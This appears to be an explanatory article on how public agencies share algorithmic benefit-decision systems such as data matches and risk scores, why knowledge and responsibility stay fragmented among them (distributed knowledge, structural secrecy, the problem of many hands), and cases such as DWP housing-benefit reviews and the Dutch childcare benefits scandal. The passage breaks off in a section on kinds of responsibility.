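# Oversight of algorithmic decision systems shared by several public agencies

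## What is a decision system spread across several agencies?

Governments use software to help decide who gets a benefit, who owes money and whom to investigate. An *algorithmic decision system* is software that makes, recommends or triggers decisions about people, together with the staff, rules and data around it. Often several agencies each run part of the system. One holds the records, another compares or scores them, and a third acts on the result. Courts or auditors examine parts of the work afterwards.

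In an imaginary country, low-paid tenants can claim housing benefit, a payment towards the rent that shrinks as earnings rise. Employers report wages to the tax agency every month. A shared data service compares those reports with the earnings tenants declared on their claims. If the two figures differ by more than a set amount, the service sends a flag to the tenant's municipality. An officer there writes to the tenant to ask for payslips. If the payslips confirm the higher figure, or if none arrive in time, the municipality suspends the payment. A ministry wrote the benefit rules and answers for them in parliament. A data-sharing board approved the exchange of records before it began. A tenant who thinks the suspension is wrong can appeal to a tribunal.

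The comparison in the middle, called a *data match*, flags people whose records at two agencies seem to conflict. A flag does not prove wrongdoing, because an employer who enters March overtime under April produces the same conflict as a tenant who hides a second job. US federal agencies use Do Not Pay, a matching service run by the Treasury, to check the people they are about to pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments*, a match there does not automatically stop a payment or necessarily mean that the person is ineligible. US law also requires an agency to let people correct matched information that it will use to deny, suspend or end a federal benefit, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights* explains.

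If the data service sends more flags than the municipality can check, the service could attach a *risk score* to each claim so that officers can start with the highest-scoring ones. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person or case is to be, for example, fraudulent or ineligible.

The tax agency and the data service are both *data suppliers*, because the tax agency supplies records to the data service, which supplies matches to the municipality. (The US Privacy Act calls the supplier in such an exchange the "source agency" and the receiver the "recipient agency".) The municipality is the *deciding agency* because it takes the formal decision that affects the tenant, even if its officers follow every flag they get. The ministry is the *policy owner*, responsible for the law and policy that the system carries out. The tribunal is an *overseer*, a body that can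 examine the operating agencies from outside.

Britain has something close to this arrangement. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax agency, holds the payroll records. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the benefits ministry, writes the rules that pick out suspicious changes, and local councils check the housing-benefit claims. DWP's *Verify Earnings and Pensions Alerts service* (2018) describes the alerts at launch, one for when a claimant starts a job and another for when pay changes sharply for someone whose income had changed at most once in the previous three months. The Northern Ireland Housing Executive (2024), which pays housing benefit there, confirmed in December of that year that it was still using the service.

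### The software can be simple

Such a system need not use artificial intelligence. Nouws and Dobbe (2024), in *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration*, treat rule-based and data-driven software together and count the public servants who operate it and the institutions around it as parts of the system. Simple software can also do damage on a large scale. Bunnell, in *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms*, reports more than 900 mistakes in the software that administered Colorado's public benefits, which led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions about medical cover, food stamps and welfare. Dividing the work among agencies causes similar trouble whether the software applies a fixed rule, matches records or scores people with a learned model (a formula whose weights come from past cases).

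Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. Each claimant has a monthly assessment period, and DWP adjusts the award to the earnings data it receives from HMRC within that period. *RTI and Universal Credit*, Revenuebenefits' online guide to the rules, shows how the timing of this data can affect awards. HMRC sends data to DWP four times a day, the last time at about 9 pm. If a worker's assessment period ends on 28 May, which is also payday, and the employer files the payroll report at 10 pm, DWP receives it on 29 May. The worker's award for the month just ended then assumes no earnings, and the award for the next month may count two wage payments.

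The employer reported on the right day, HMRC sent its data on schedule and DWP's software applied the regulation as written, so nobody broke a rule. Some higher earners gain over the two months, but others lose a work allowance, the part of their wages that the calculation ignores each month. In 2020 DWP lost a Court of Appeal case about two monthly salaries falling in one period, and the government then gave DWP a power to move a payment to a different period. The software still uses the date of receipt first, so, as Revenuebenefits notes, claimants may have to spot the error and ask DWP to move the payment.

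Matching needs an identifier that both agencies hold. DWP relies on the National Insurance number, a personal number for tax and benefits, to attach earnings to a claimant straight away, but HMRC does not require employers to include it. According to a document published by the UK Parliament, the number is missing from 0.75% of payroll returns, or about 325,000 a month. HMRC can collect tax well enough without it, but DWP's claimants bear the consequences when it is missing.

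DWP's risk model for housing benefit is a simple learned model. The *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative*, DWP guidance for councils last updated in 2021, describes regression equations that use traits such as tenancy type, age, gender, savings and number of dependants. Each claim gets a score based on the probability that the entitlement will change. The model doesn't account for whether the council has just reviewed the claim. Claims for supported accommodation (housing that comes with care or supervision) score high because they are two to three times as likely to end, so a council could check such a claim in May and find it near the top of the list again in June. DWP responded by letting a council use its discretion to skip a claim it had recently checked.

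*DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that two in three of the "high risk" claims reviewed in the pilot had the wrong amount in payment, but only one in three did in the first three years of real use. Without the error rate among claims picked at random, these figures don't show whether the score beats chance.

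### Four ways to divide the work

Agencies split this kind of work in four main ways.

1. One agency supplies raw data and another does the working out. HMRC's payroll feed for Universal Credit is an example.
2. One agency supplies a finished match or score. Every month DWP sends councils a file with a risk score for each live housing-benefit claim, as DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026) sets out.
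3. Several agencies write to a shared database. SUWInet, the network through which Dutch benefit agencies automatically exchange records, comes close; Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, describe it as intricately linking the agencies' processes and data.
4. One level of government runs a system whose rules another level sets. Michigan ran an automatic check on federal food aid that cut off anyone with an outstanding felony warrant, and by Bunnell's account it wrongly disqualified more than 19,000 people.

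How a system is split between agencies determines what the deciding agency can check. If it receives raw data, it can see the figures and controls the rule it applies to them, but if it receives a finished score, it usually cannot see how the score was calculated. In a shared database, it may be hard to tell who entered a record, when, and for what purpose. When another level of government sets the rules, its officials rarely meet claimants, and the officials who do cannot change the rules.

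Real systems mix these arrangements. In the imaginary housing-benefit case, the tax agency supplies raw data, the data service supplies a finished match, and the municipality applies the ministry's rules. One error can therefore pass through three kinds of handover before it affects the tenant's rent.

### Operating, managing, approving and overseeing

People use "oversight" for jobs that have little in common. *Operating* a system means doing its daily work, such as running matches, reading flags and suspending payments. Nouws and Dobbe separate operators from the designers who specify the software, and note that operators often lack the information or resources to oversee it, so choices made during design already limit what they can do.

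*Managing* a system means setting its targets, money and staff, and watching performance. DWP does a good deal of this with councils. It has about £10.3 million for housing-benefit reviews in the year to March 2027, an average of £30.13 per review. It expects councils to complete all the reviews it funds, monitors the number of reviews and the resulting changes in benefit, and may take money back from a council that does not improve. The councils deal with the claimants. Test Valley Borough Council, an English district council, tells residents on its web page *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* that it will suspend the claim of anyone who has not completed the review within a month of its letter, and that selection does not imply suspicion.

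DWP monitors councils closely, but it is not an overseer in this scheme because it owns the policy, supplies the scores and pays for the reviews. Its monitoring can establish whether a council did the reviews DWP wanted, but someone else has to judge whether DWP should have wanted them.

*Approving in advance* means examining a plan before it affects anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* describes how this works in the United States. Every federal agency that takes part in a matching programme must have a Data Integrity Board, which approves the written agreement between the agencies and oversees the programme. The law also requires a cost-benefit analysis. The agency's senior officials sit on the board with its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, so the check is mostly internal. The data-sharing board in the imaginary case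 has a similar task. It reads a description of the match before any tenants have been suspended, so it has no actual cases to examine.

Bodies that neither run nor manage the system *oversee it from outside*, and their powers differ a lot. A tribunal hears the cases that tenants bring and can overturn a suspension. An auditor can sample all the files, including those of tenants who never complained, but usually cannot restore anyone's money.

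### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

Public auditors have their own words for divided work. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines three of them in GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015):

- *Fragmentation*: more than one agency, or more than one organisation within an agency, works in the same broad area of national need, and there are opportunities to improve the service.
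- *Overlap*: several agencies or programmes have similar goals, do similar things to reach them, or target similar people.
- *Duplication*: two or more agencies or programmes do the same activities, or provide the same services to the same people.

In the imaginary case, several agencies share the work, so it is fragmented if there is something to improve. It would overlap if the ministry set up its own team to look for undeclared earnings, and it would be duplicated if that team and the municipality both asked the same tenant for the same payslips.

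British councils faced a minor form of duplication when the same claimant appeared in both the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) file of risk scores and its separate file of data matches. DWP told councils that had begun a full review to mark the match as already under investigation. If the review had started after the match, DWP told them to enter a start date one day before the match, because the spreadsheet would otherwise reject the entry. This spared the claimant a second review but left a false start date in DWP's records.

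GAO says that its definitions don't indicate what causes these conditions or whether their effects are good or bad, though its definition of fragmentation already assumes room for improvement. In GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), 17 of the 38 new topics concern fragmentation, overlap or duplication. The auditors say that managing these conditions badly can lead to poor information about what works, wasted money, barriers for people who need a service, and fraud.

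Those problems are real, but the three terms mostly describe agencies that do similar work. They are less useful for agencies that do different work in sequence. The imaginary system could have no overlap or duplication and still suspend the wrong tenant, because a wage record that was good enough for tax was not good enough for rent. GAO's guide does address this in one step, where analysts consider whether a programme relies on another to achieve its results and how a change in one would affect the other.

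### Why governments divide the work

There can be good reasons to divide a task among several agencies. GAO's 2015 and 2026 reports both accept that a task may be so complex or large that several agencies should share it, and there are also more specific reasons.

Some of the division comes from legal mandates. British councils have a statutory duty to administer housing benefit, as DWP's *Housing Benefit subsidy claims good practice guide* (2015) notes, so DWP cannot take the decisions itself. Under HMRC's *Information Disclosure Guide*, councils may request earnings data from the tax agency only through DWP, for purposes such as investigating benefit offences or checking the accuracy of housing-benefit information.

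Expertise is another reason. A tax agency knows payroll, and a council knows its landlords and hostels. DWP tells councils that they do not have to follow the order of its risk scores and should use local knowledge to choose which claims to review first.

Privacy is another reason to keep agencies' records separate. People hand over information for one purpose, and separation limits what any one official can find out about them. The Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, made this argument against a 2025 executive order on "information silos". The group argued that agreements stating why an agency wants data and how it may use them are safeguards, and that the order weakened them by letting agencies simply ask for the data. Supporters of wider sharing can reply that keeping records separate also hides errors and fraud. Both arguments have some merit, and every data-sharing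 board has to weigh them.

The tribunal is a separate body because of the separation of powers. If the municipality heard appeals against its own suspensions, or the ministry could instruct the judges, a tenant would have nobody independent to turn to. Because the tribunal is independent, it also takes no part in the daily running of the match, so it learns of a faulty rule only when a tenant appeals.

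## Why can every agency know its part and none know the whole?

Each body in the imaginary housing-benefit case sees a different part of the work. Suppose the municipality runs short of staff, stops asking flagged tenants for payslips, and starts suspending the benefit of every tenant the data service flags. The data service knows from an old trial that most tenants it flags are entitled to their benefit, but it assumes that the municipality checks them. Anyone who knew both the trial result and that the checks had stopped could work out that most suspensions are now wrong. Nobody does, because the trial result is in the data service's files and only the municipality has a record of the change.

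### Distributed knowledge

Computer scientists call this situation *distributed knowledge*. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines the term for networks of processors that can each act only on local information. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know that fact. In the paper's simplest example, one member knows that A is true and another knows that if A is true, B is true. The group then has distributed knowledge of B, even if neither member knows B. Here, the data service knows that most flags concern eligible tenants (A). The municipality suspends everyone it gets a flag for, so it knows that if A is true, most of its suspensions are wrong (B).

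Halpern and Moses arrange the possible states of a group's knowledge from weakest to strongest:

- The group has distributed knowledge of the fact.
- Someone in the group knows it.
- Everyone in the group knows it.
- The group has *common knowledge* of it: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Each state implies the weaker ones, and all of them imply that the fact is true, but the reverse doesn't hold. If nobody had ever tested the flags, most suspensions could be wrong, and the agencies might not find out even if they pooled all their files.

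An analyst at the ministry who puts the two facts together knows the whole problem. If she then writes to each agency separately, they all know it too, but they still lack common knowledge, because the data service cannot tell whether the municipality has read its letter. This matters when the agencies have to coordinate. The data service could flag only larger differences in earnings, or the municipality could bring back the payslip check. Each may wait for the other, or both may act and let more ineligible claimants through. A meeting works better than letters because everyone there sees the others hear the news.

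Halpern and Moses prove that a group cannot gain common knowledge by sending messages if the messages might not arrive. Agencies can usually manage without common knowledge. They most need at least one person to learn what the group knows only in pieces, which Halpern and Moses call *fact discovery*. One of their examples is deadlock, in which several programs each wait for another and none can continue. No single program can detect deadlock from its own state, so a separate procedure has to collect the information.

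Halpern and Moses show that all the levels of group knowledge merge when processors share a memory and their knowledge depends only on its contents. A shared database would not have the same effect for agencies, because officials know a great deal that is not in any database, such as what a field means in practice or which check their colleagues gave up last month.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, 2,000 of 100,000 housing-benefit claimants are ineligible. The match flags 90% of the ineligible claimants (1,800 people) and 5% of the 98,000 eligible ones (4,900 people), which comes to 6,700 people, or 6.7% of all claimants. Most of the flags are wrong, even though the match flags only 5% of eligible claimants, because eligible claimants outnumber ineligible ones 49 to 1.

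The payslip check clears 70% of the wrongly flagged claimants and mistakenly clears 5% of the rightly flagged ones. The municipality suspends the rest, 1,470 eligible people and 1,710 ineligible ones. Without the check, it suspends all 6,700 flagged claimants, which catches 90 more ineligible people but stops payments to 3,430 more eligible ones, about 38 for each extra ineligible claimant caught.

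The table assumes that one in ten wrongly suspended tenants appeals, and that all of them win.

| Body | What it counts | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax agency | Payroll reports that arrive on time | 99% | 99% |
| Data service | Claimants flagged | 6,700 (6.7%) | 6,700 (6.7%) |
| Municipality | Payments suspended | 3,180 | 6,700 |
| Ministry | Ineligible claimants still being paid | 290 | 200 |
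| Tribunal | Appeals that tenants win | 147 | 490 |
| Nobody | Eligible claimants suspended | 1,470 | 4,900 |

The data service's match rate stays the same because it still matches records in the same way. The municipality does less work on each case and suspends more than twice as many payments. If it records a saving for every suspension, its recorded savings also more than double. The ministry's estimate of overpayments falls by almost a third, but the ministry samples only claims still in payment, so wrongly suspended tenants cannot appear in the sample.

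The only figure that looks alarming is the tribunal's number of appeals, which arrives months later. A judge who sees that number rise can't tell whether the municipality is making more mistakes or tenants have become more willing to complain.

HMRC made a similar change in 2025, when it compared child benefit claims with Home Office travel records to find families who had left the country. The Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact* reports that HMRC was short of experienced staff and removed a check against payroll records. The newspaper quotes auditors who found that HMRC had suspended payments for more eligible claimants than necessary.

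### How the knowledge stays in pieces

Two agencies may use the same word for different things. Suppose the tax agency records "earnings" before pension contributions, while the housing agency's rules count them after. A tenant who earns 2,000 a month and pays 150 into a pension correctly declares 1,850 to the housing agency, so comparing the two records shows a difference of 150 every month. Each agency can check its own record and find it accurate. Segeren and colleagues list differing definitions, along with wrong and late data, among the risks of automatic exchange between Dutch benefit agencies. The thesis behind that work, *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain* (Segeren, 2024), adds that the resulting problems are hard to trace.

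An agency can also misread a record that another agency collected for a different purpose. The Northern Irish news site The Detail reports in *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* that HMRC took airline bookings as a sign that families had emigrated, but some of the families had never used the bookings. Someone who works with travel records every day probably knows that people don't always take the trips they book, but a child benefit officer has less reason to know this.

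Segeren and colleagues note that a change in one agency's data sometimes takes effect elsewhere automatically. Errors can therefore spread without anyone acting, but someone usually has to chase the corrections. Suppose an employer reports a bonus twice. The match flags the tenant, the municipality suspends the rent payment, and its debt team starts to recover earlier payments. The employer's correction in May fixes the tax record, but the suspension and the debt are separate decisions that stand until someone reopens them. The tax agency may not know who used the wrong figure.

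Complaints could reveal a common cause if someone added them up. But an officer who restores one tenant's payment can close the case without recording what went wrong. The 490 successful appeals in the example come to about nine a week, and a tribunal with ten judges could decide them without anyone noticing a pattern. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. *Overlooking the obvious* (van der Heijden and Kuipers, 2026) describes how officials responsible for the policy treated hardship as isolated incidents.

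Agencies also tend to measure what they have promised to deliver. HMRC estimated that its use of travel data would save £366 million before costs over five years, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor. The auditors' own analysis found that HMRC confirmed the claimant was ineligible in 38% of the matches it investigated, down from 54% in the pilot. The office's summary, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, adds that HMRC had not considered the effect on claimants and must make sure it can monitor their experience in future. An agency has little incentive to count its wrong suspensions, because counting them takes staff time and reduces the saving it can report. The Dutch tax authority had an even stronger reason to look only at the money,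 because its special anti-fraud teams had to bring in revenue for the ministries above them.

Finally, the law limits what agencies may share. Dunton (2026) notes in *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* that HMRC could use the travel data because the Digital Economy Act 2017 gives departments data-sharing powers. Such powers can leave gaps. If the agreement in the imaginary case covers flags going to the municipality but not results coming back, the data service never learns which flags were wrong. Privacy is a good reason to withhold a tenant's file but a much weaker one for withholding a total, because the municipality could report how many flags the payslips disproved without naming anyone. If no such total exists, the law is probably not the main obstacle.

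### Structural secrecy

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. In a NASA volume on the history of spaceflight (2006), she names *structural secrecy* as one cause of both accidents. She means that the organisation's structure hid how serious a problem was from the people responsible for technical oversight, which can happen without anyone deliberately keeping a secret.

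For years before the Challenger and Columbia accidents, engineers had seen damage that the shuttle's design did not allow. Hot gas had eroded the booster seals before Challenger, and foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the orbiter before Columbia. The warning signs were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none. Some signs seemed too unusual to recur, and others came so often that they looked normal. The engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage and passed that conclusion up the hierarchy. NASA opened its four-level pre-launch review to everyone and encouraged people to challenge one another, but the reviewers relied on the project groups' analysis and endorsed their conclusion. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally.

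Distributed knowledge is what a group could work out by combining its members' information. Vaughan's account helps explain why groups often fail to do this, and why more reporting may not help. Organizational structure affects both where information goes and how people interpret it. If the municipality reports to the ministry that suspensions are up and overpayments are down, the ministry receives the municipality's interpretation along with its numbers.

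The two accidents Vaughan studied happened within one agency and its contractors, so applying the idea to separate agencies extends it. The extension seems reasonable, since separate agencies have fewer meetings at which someone could object. In a later article, *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024), Vaughan credits Turner (1978) with finding "failures of foresight" in the relations between organisations as well as inside them.

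Organisations can divide their work and still avoid such failures. The same article compares NASA with American air traffic control, which is also spread over many sites and short of money but has kept flying safe. Its controllers follow strict rules when they hand an aircraft over to the next site. The comparison is imperfect, because airliners are standardised and the shuttle was experimental. Still, a controller who hands over an aircraft knows who is responsible for it next, whereas the data service in the housing case sends a flag and may never learn what happened to the tenant.

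### Infrastructure-level bureaucracy and the digital cage

Structural secrecy mainly concerns people at the top who cannot see what happens below. The public administration scholars Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak describe a different problem in *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy* (2023). They use the childcare benefits scandal to introduce the term *infrastructure-level bureaucracy*, and argue that organisations can fail to understand the reasoning behind their own decisions when they exchange data and analyse it with algorithms. If a tenant asks for reasons, an officer who has only a finished flag may have to refer the tenant to the data service, which did not take the decision.

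The term *digital cage* comes from *The digital cage* (Peeters and Widlak, 2018), a study of the Dutch civil registry. *Dismantling Digital Cages* (Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe, 2022) defines it as the rigidity of algorithms and information architectures through which "automation [creates] its own reality". The abstract of Widlak's NLUUG talk, *The Digital Cage*, gives the example of Esther, a model citizen who travels abroad too often for work and loses almost everything, from her parking permit to her right to vote. According to the abstract, the government does not know who uses its data or what the consequences of a registration error are, and it cannot correct the errors.

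The digital cage explains how harm can continue after somebody notices it. An officer may meet a tenant, read her payslips and see that the flag is wrong, but still have no way to overrule the record. *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka* (Nouws, 2026) describes how rigid software moves discretion from front-line staff to its designers, who may not know that the tenant needs an exception.

### Did somebody know all along?

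The people in charge may deserve more blame than these explanations suggest. Often somebody knew of the problem and gave a warning, which others ignored. Van der Heijden and Kuipers compare the childcare scandal with the earthquakes that gas extraction caused in the Dutch province of Groningen. After an earthquake there in 2012, the head of the state mining inspectorate warned the economics minister that extraction should stop as quickly and completely as possible. The minister commissioned more research, and extraction rose substantially in 2013 and 2014. The minister had been told of both the danger and the remedy, so nobody needed to pool information.

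The childcare case is less clear-cut. In 2014 some tax officials wanted to reclaim only the contribution that parents had failed to pay, instead of the whole benefit. They took the idea to the social affairs ministry, which rejected their concerns and left the law unchanged. The tax authority saw itself as merely carrying out the law, so it dropped the matter. Ministry officials often regarded hardship as an implementation problem, and therefore the tax authority's responsibility. Van der Heijden and Kuipers also report that the tax authority could raise concerns only at the fourth level of the ministry's hierarchy, and that urgent warnings often became dry policy memos on the way up. The minister allegedly never heard explicitly about the 2014 discussions.

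In both cases, some officials knew enough to justify a change well before it came. This is strong evidence against the excuse that nobody could have known, but weaker evidence that somebody *usually* knows. Van der Heijden and Kuipers chose cases in which inaction was easy to observe, and parliament had already questioned witnesses about both under oath. Harm that nobody has pieced together leaves no warning memos and is less likely to lead to an inquiry. Hindsight also makes old warnings look clearer than they were at the time, as Vaughan points out about the shuttle. However, ministers have an obvious interest in saying that nobody told them.

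How much a person knew about the problem also matters. A complaints officer may know that one family is in debt because of a wrong decision, but not whether there are ten such families or ten thousand. The Groningen inspectorate had reached a conclusion about the whole gas field. But by law it depended on the gas company for operational data, and officials often dismissed its concerns because it lacked data on the earthquakes. Missing information can make a warning easier to ignore, so both explanations can be true of the same case.

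### How to tell missing information from ignored information

The difference has practical consequences. A new data feed won't help if the minister has already read the warning, and a braver minister won't help if nobody has counted the wrong suspensions. Several kinds of evidence can help an investigator tell which it was:

- **The written record.** A dated document that describes the general problem, sent to someone with the power to fix it, is good evidence that the recipient ignored it. The absence of such a document proves less. Dutch tax officials spoke of a "tummy ache" about reclaiming benefits, but the responsible state secretary testified that no memo at the executive level mentioned it.
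- **The scope of the warning.** "This tenant's payslips are correct" is about one case. "We suspend people without looking at their payslips" is about a practice. If officials received only warnings of the first kind, they may have lacked the whole picture, though a large pile of them should have made someone curious.
- **The reply.** Around 2012, Dutch officials discussed the harsh effects of reclaiming all the benefits paid to parents at one childcare provider. They concluded that the law needed better explanation, not amendment. Officials who answer a warning in this way have received it.
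- **What happened next.** The National Audit Office found that HMRC took steps to improve its child benefit checks within two to four weeks of problems emerging. That suggests that missing information was at least part of the trouble. In Groningen, by contrast, the minister had the warning and extraction increased.
- **Whether anyone could have done the sum.** If the municipality never recorded what the payslips showed, nobody could have calculated how many flags were wrong. An investigator should then ask who decided not to record it. In 1993 an advisory committee reported that gas extraction could cause earthquakes in Groningen, and officials accepted its forecast that they would be mild and saw no need for further research. The information they lacked later was missing partly because they had chosen not to look for it.

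## Who is responsible when each agency did only its part?

Finding out who knew what does not settle who should answer for the result. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority and the social affairs ministry could each say the other was responsible.

Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people or bodies contributed. The American political philosopher Dennis Thompson, who named the problem, observed in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to assign moral responsibility to any of them. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top, or everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and proposed asking instead what each official caused and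 chose.

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens examined how to assign responsibility within complex organisations, where many people contribute to an outcome, in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998). The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had already examined the same problem in computing. *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) adds three obstacles that come with software: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and owners of programs disclaim liability for them. A municipal officer can deflect blame by telling a tenant that the system flagged her and that another agency runs it.

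### The argument, premise by premise

The problem can be put as a short argument:

1. A body is responsible for a harm only if it helped to cause the harm, knew what it was doing, and could have acted otherwise.
2. In a chain of agencies, each body may lack at least one of these.
3. So there can be a harm that the agencies produced together and for which none of them is responsible.

In the hypothetical housing-benefit case, wrong suspensions rose from 1,470 to 4,900 when the municipality dropped its payslip check, and each body involved can offer some defence of its conduct.

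| Body | What it contributed | What it did not know | Why it might plead that it had no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax agency | Wage reports | How others use the reports | It has to record what employers send |
| Data service | Flags | That the payslip checks had stopped | Its agreement tells it to send every flag |
| Municipality | Suspensions | That most flags were wrong | It had too few staff |
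| Ministry | Rules and money | Both of these facts | Parliament fixed the budget |

If all the pleas succeed, nobody is to blame for 4,900 tenants losing their rent money. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) examines each plea in turn and finds most of them weaker than they look.

On the usual test, a body caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In this sense, the flags caused all 4,900 wrong suspensions, and the decision to drop the check caused 3,430 of them. Those figures total 8,330, more than the number of tenants harmed, so we cannot use causation to split the blame into shares that add up to the whole. Thompson instead asks what we had a right to expect of each contributor. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the crew on the rig, but if the executive neglected a duty, that neglect can still count as one of the main causes.

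The test also fails when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose an address match flags the same tenant in the same week, and either flag would have stopped her rent. Removing one flag would not have prevented the suspension, so neither seems to be a cause. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had the other sufficient one been absent. The same reasoning answers an officer who says that a colleague would have signed the letter anyway. If that excuse worked, the colleague could use it too, and no one would be responsible for signing the letter.

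People who say they had no choice usually had choices but disliked them all. The municipality could not check all 6,700 flags, but it could have checked some and kept paying the other tenants, or asked the data service to flag only larger differences in earnings. It could also have told the ministry. Thompson makes the same point about the regulators of deep-water drilling, who perhaps had to allow the drilling but had the authority to demand more spending on safety. Limited resources reduce the municipality's blame, but they don't explain why it resolved every doubt against the tenant.

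How the harm is described also matters. No one in the chain caused "hardship among tenants" alone, but the municipality stopped checking payslips, the data service did not share its trial result, and the ministry never asked how many suspensions were wrong. Described this way, the case looks less like a void, in which no contributor is responsible for the outcome, and more like fragmented responsibility, in which different bodies are responsible for different features of it.

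Thompson concedes that the damage can exceed the sum of individual faults, even after each person has received all the blame they deserve. The municipality's manager, for example, made a bad decision about workload, and thousands of people fell behind on their rent.

### A duty to find out

Ignorance is the excuse that best fits agencies in a data chain, because they really are ignorant. Thompson accepts it only if the ignorance is neither deliberate nor negligent. On this view, an executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable. If staff have strong incentives to finish quickly, for example, a competent manager should expect them to cut corners on safety.

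The data service does badly by that standard. It knew that most of its flags were wrong (about 73 in a hundred in the worked example), so catching the errors depended on the municipality's check, and public bodies with more cases than staff often drop checks. The data service could have picked a hundred flags and asked the municipality what the payslips had shown. The municipality would have had to answer that it no longer asked for them.

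The municipality's defense is no better, since it could have asked how accurate the flags were before relying on them alone. The tax agency has a stronger case because it supplies wage records for many purposes and can't track every use, though it could keep a list of recipients to notify of corrections. Thompson would let the standard of care depend partly on what is at stake. That seems right, since an agency whose records can cut off someone's rent money should ask more questions than one whose records go into a statistical yearbook.

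European data protection law contains a version of this duty. Tombal, Willem and De Terwangne (2022) explain in *Legal framework for the use of artificial intelligence and automated decision-making* that a public authority planning to detect benefit fraud by automated processing must first carry out an impact assessment. The authority must describe the processing and its purpose, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to people, and list the safeguards. One assessment may cover a set of similar operations. If a high risk remains, the authority must consult the data protection regulator, which can ban the system.

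An assessment of the imaginary match would surely have listed the payslip check as a safeguard. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires a review when the risk changes, and the risk changed when the check stopped. But the people who would have had to notice the change worked at the municipality, while the data service may well have held the assessment. A duty to identify risks works poorly when each agency assumes that another is responsible for it.

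### Responsibility for the arrangement

Thompson bases blame on the design rather than the outcome. On this view, officials who had the knowledge and power to change a defective structure but did not are responsible for the harm that follows, even when many others contributed to it.

In the housing case, this places responsibility on the ministry and the people who drafted a data-sharing agreement under which the data service got no results back. But responsibility for the design is also spread across many people. The lawyer who drafted the agreement may have retired, and those who knew of the defect may not have had the power to fix it. Officials may not even realise that they are designing anything. Nouws defends the proposition that public servants underestimate their influence on algorithmic systems as long as they don't think of themselves as designers.

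Thompson therefore applies the idea of responsibility to future failures. Under his proposal, investigators separate individual errors from structural defects after a failure, and the government then names particular people to monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If the structure fails again, everyone knows whom to ask. HMRC's child benefit match, for example, had no single responsible owner. These overseers must be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and knowledgeable, so that they can't plead ignorance. The two requirements conflict because people learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. Thompson also admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved.

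Talk about design can become a polite way of blaming nobody. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to assign individual blame, and one of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have split the commission. Thompson thinks this omission made its report a worse guide for later decision makers. An inquiry into the housing match would have the same flaw if it recommended better "information flows" and never mentioned the manager who cancelled the payslip check.

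### Can the whole be responsible when no member is?

One could also hold the group responsible. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a collective can be responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is, which he calls the "problem of no hands". This might happen with the data-sharing board in the imaginary case if, for example, the board has three members and approves a match when a majority accepts each of three conditions.

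| | Wage records are accurate enough | The municipality will check every flag | Tenants can appeal in time | The match should go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Board, by its rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the board approves a match that all three members oppose, and each can truthfully say they were against it.

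In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that philosophers reach such conclusions too quickly. The example of the board supports their view. The members could have compared their final opinions before signing, and any of them could have asked to change the voting rule, but they chose to rely on the procedure.

Holding an organisation responsible still has practical advantages, because it remains after its officials have moved on and it has money. Thompson doesn't object to fining organisations, with or without a theory of their moral agency, but rejects holding *only* the organisation responsible, since its members are then all equally guilty or all excused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes two opposing worries, that blaming a group may be unjust to members who did no harm and that refusing to blame it may leave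 serious harms unprevented.

Fining public bodies creates a further problem, because a fine on the municipality reduces its budget for payslip checks. In the housing case, the tax agency, the data service, the municipality and the ministry are also separate organisations with no common board or bank account, so there may be no "whole" to hold responsible unless a statute creates one.

### Task, account, liability and repair

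Some of the confusion comes from using one word for four different things.

*Responsibility for a task* means having the job of doing it, as the municipality has the job of deciding claims. The assignment may be out of date, and Nouws and Dobbe warn that formal responsibilities may not match people's real influence over a system. If officers follow every flag, the data service in effect decides claims, though no law gives it that task.

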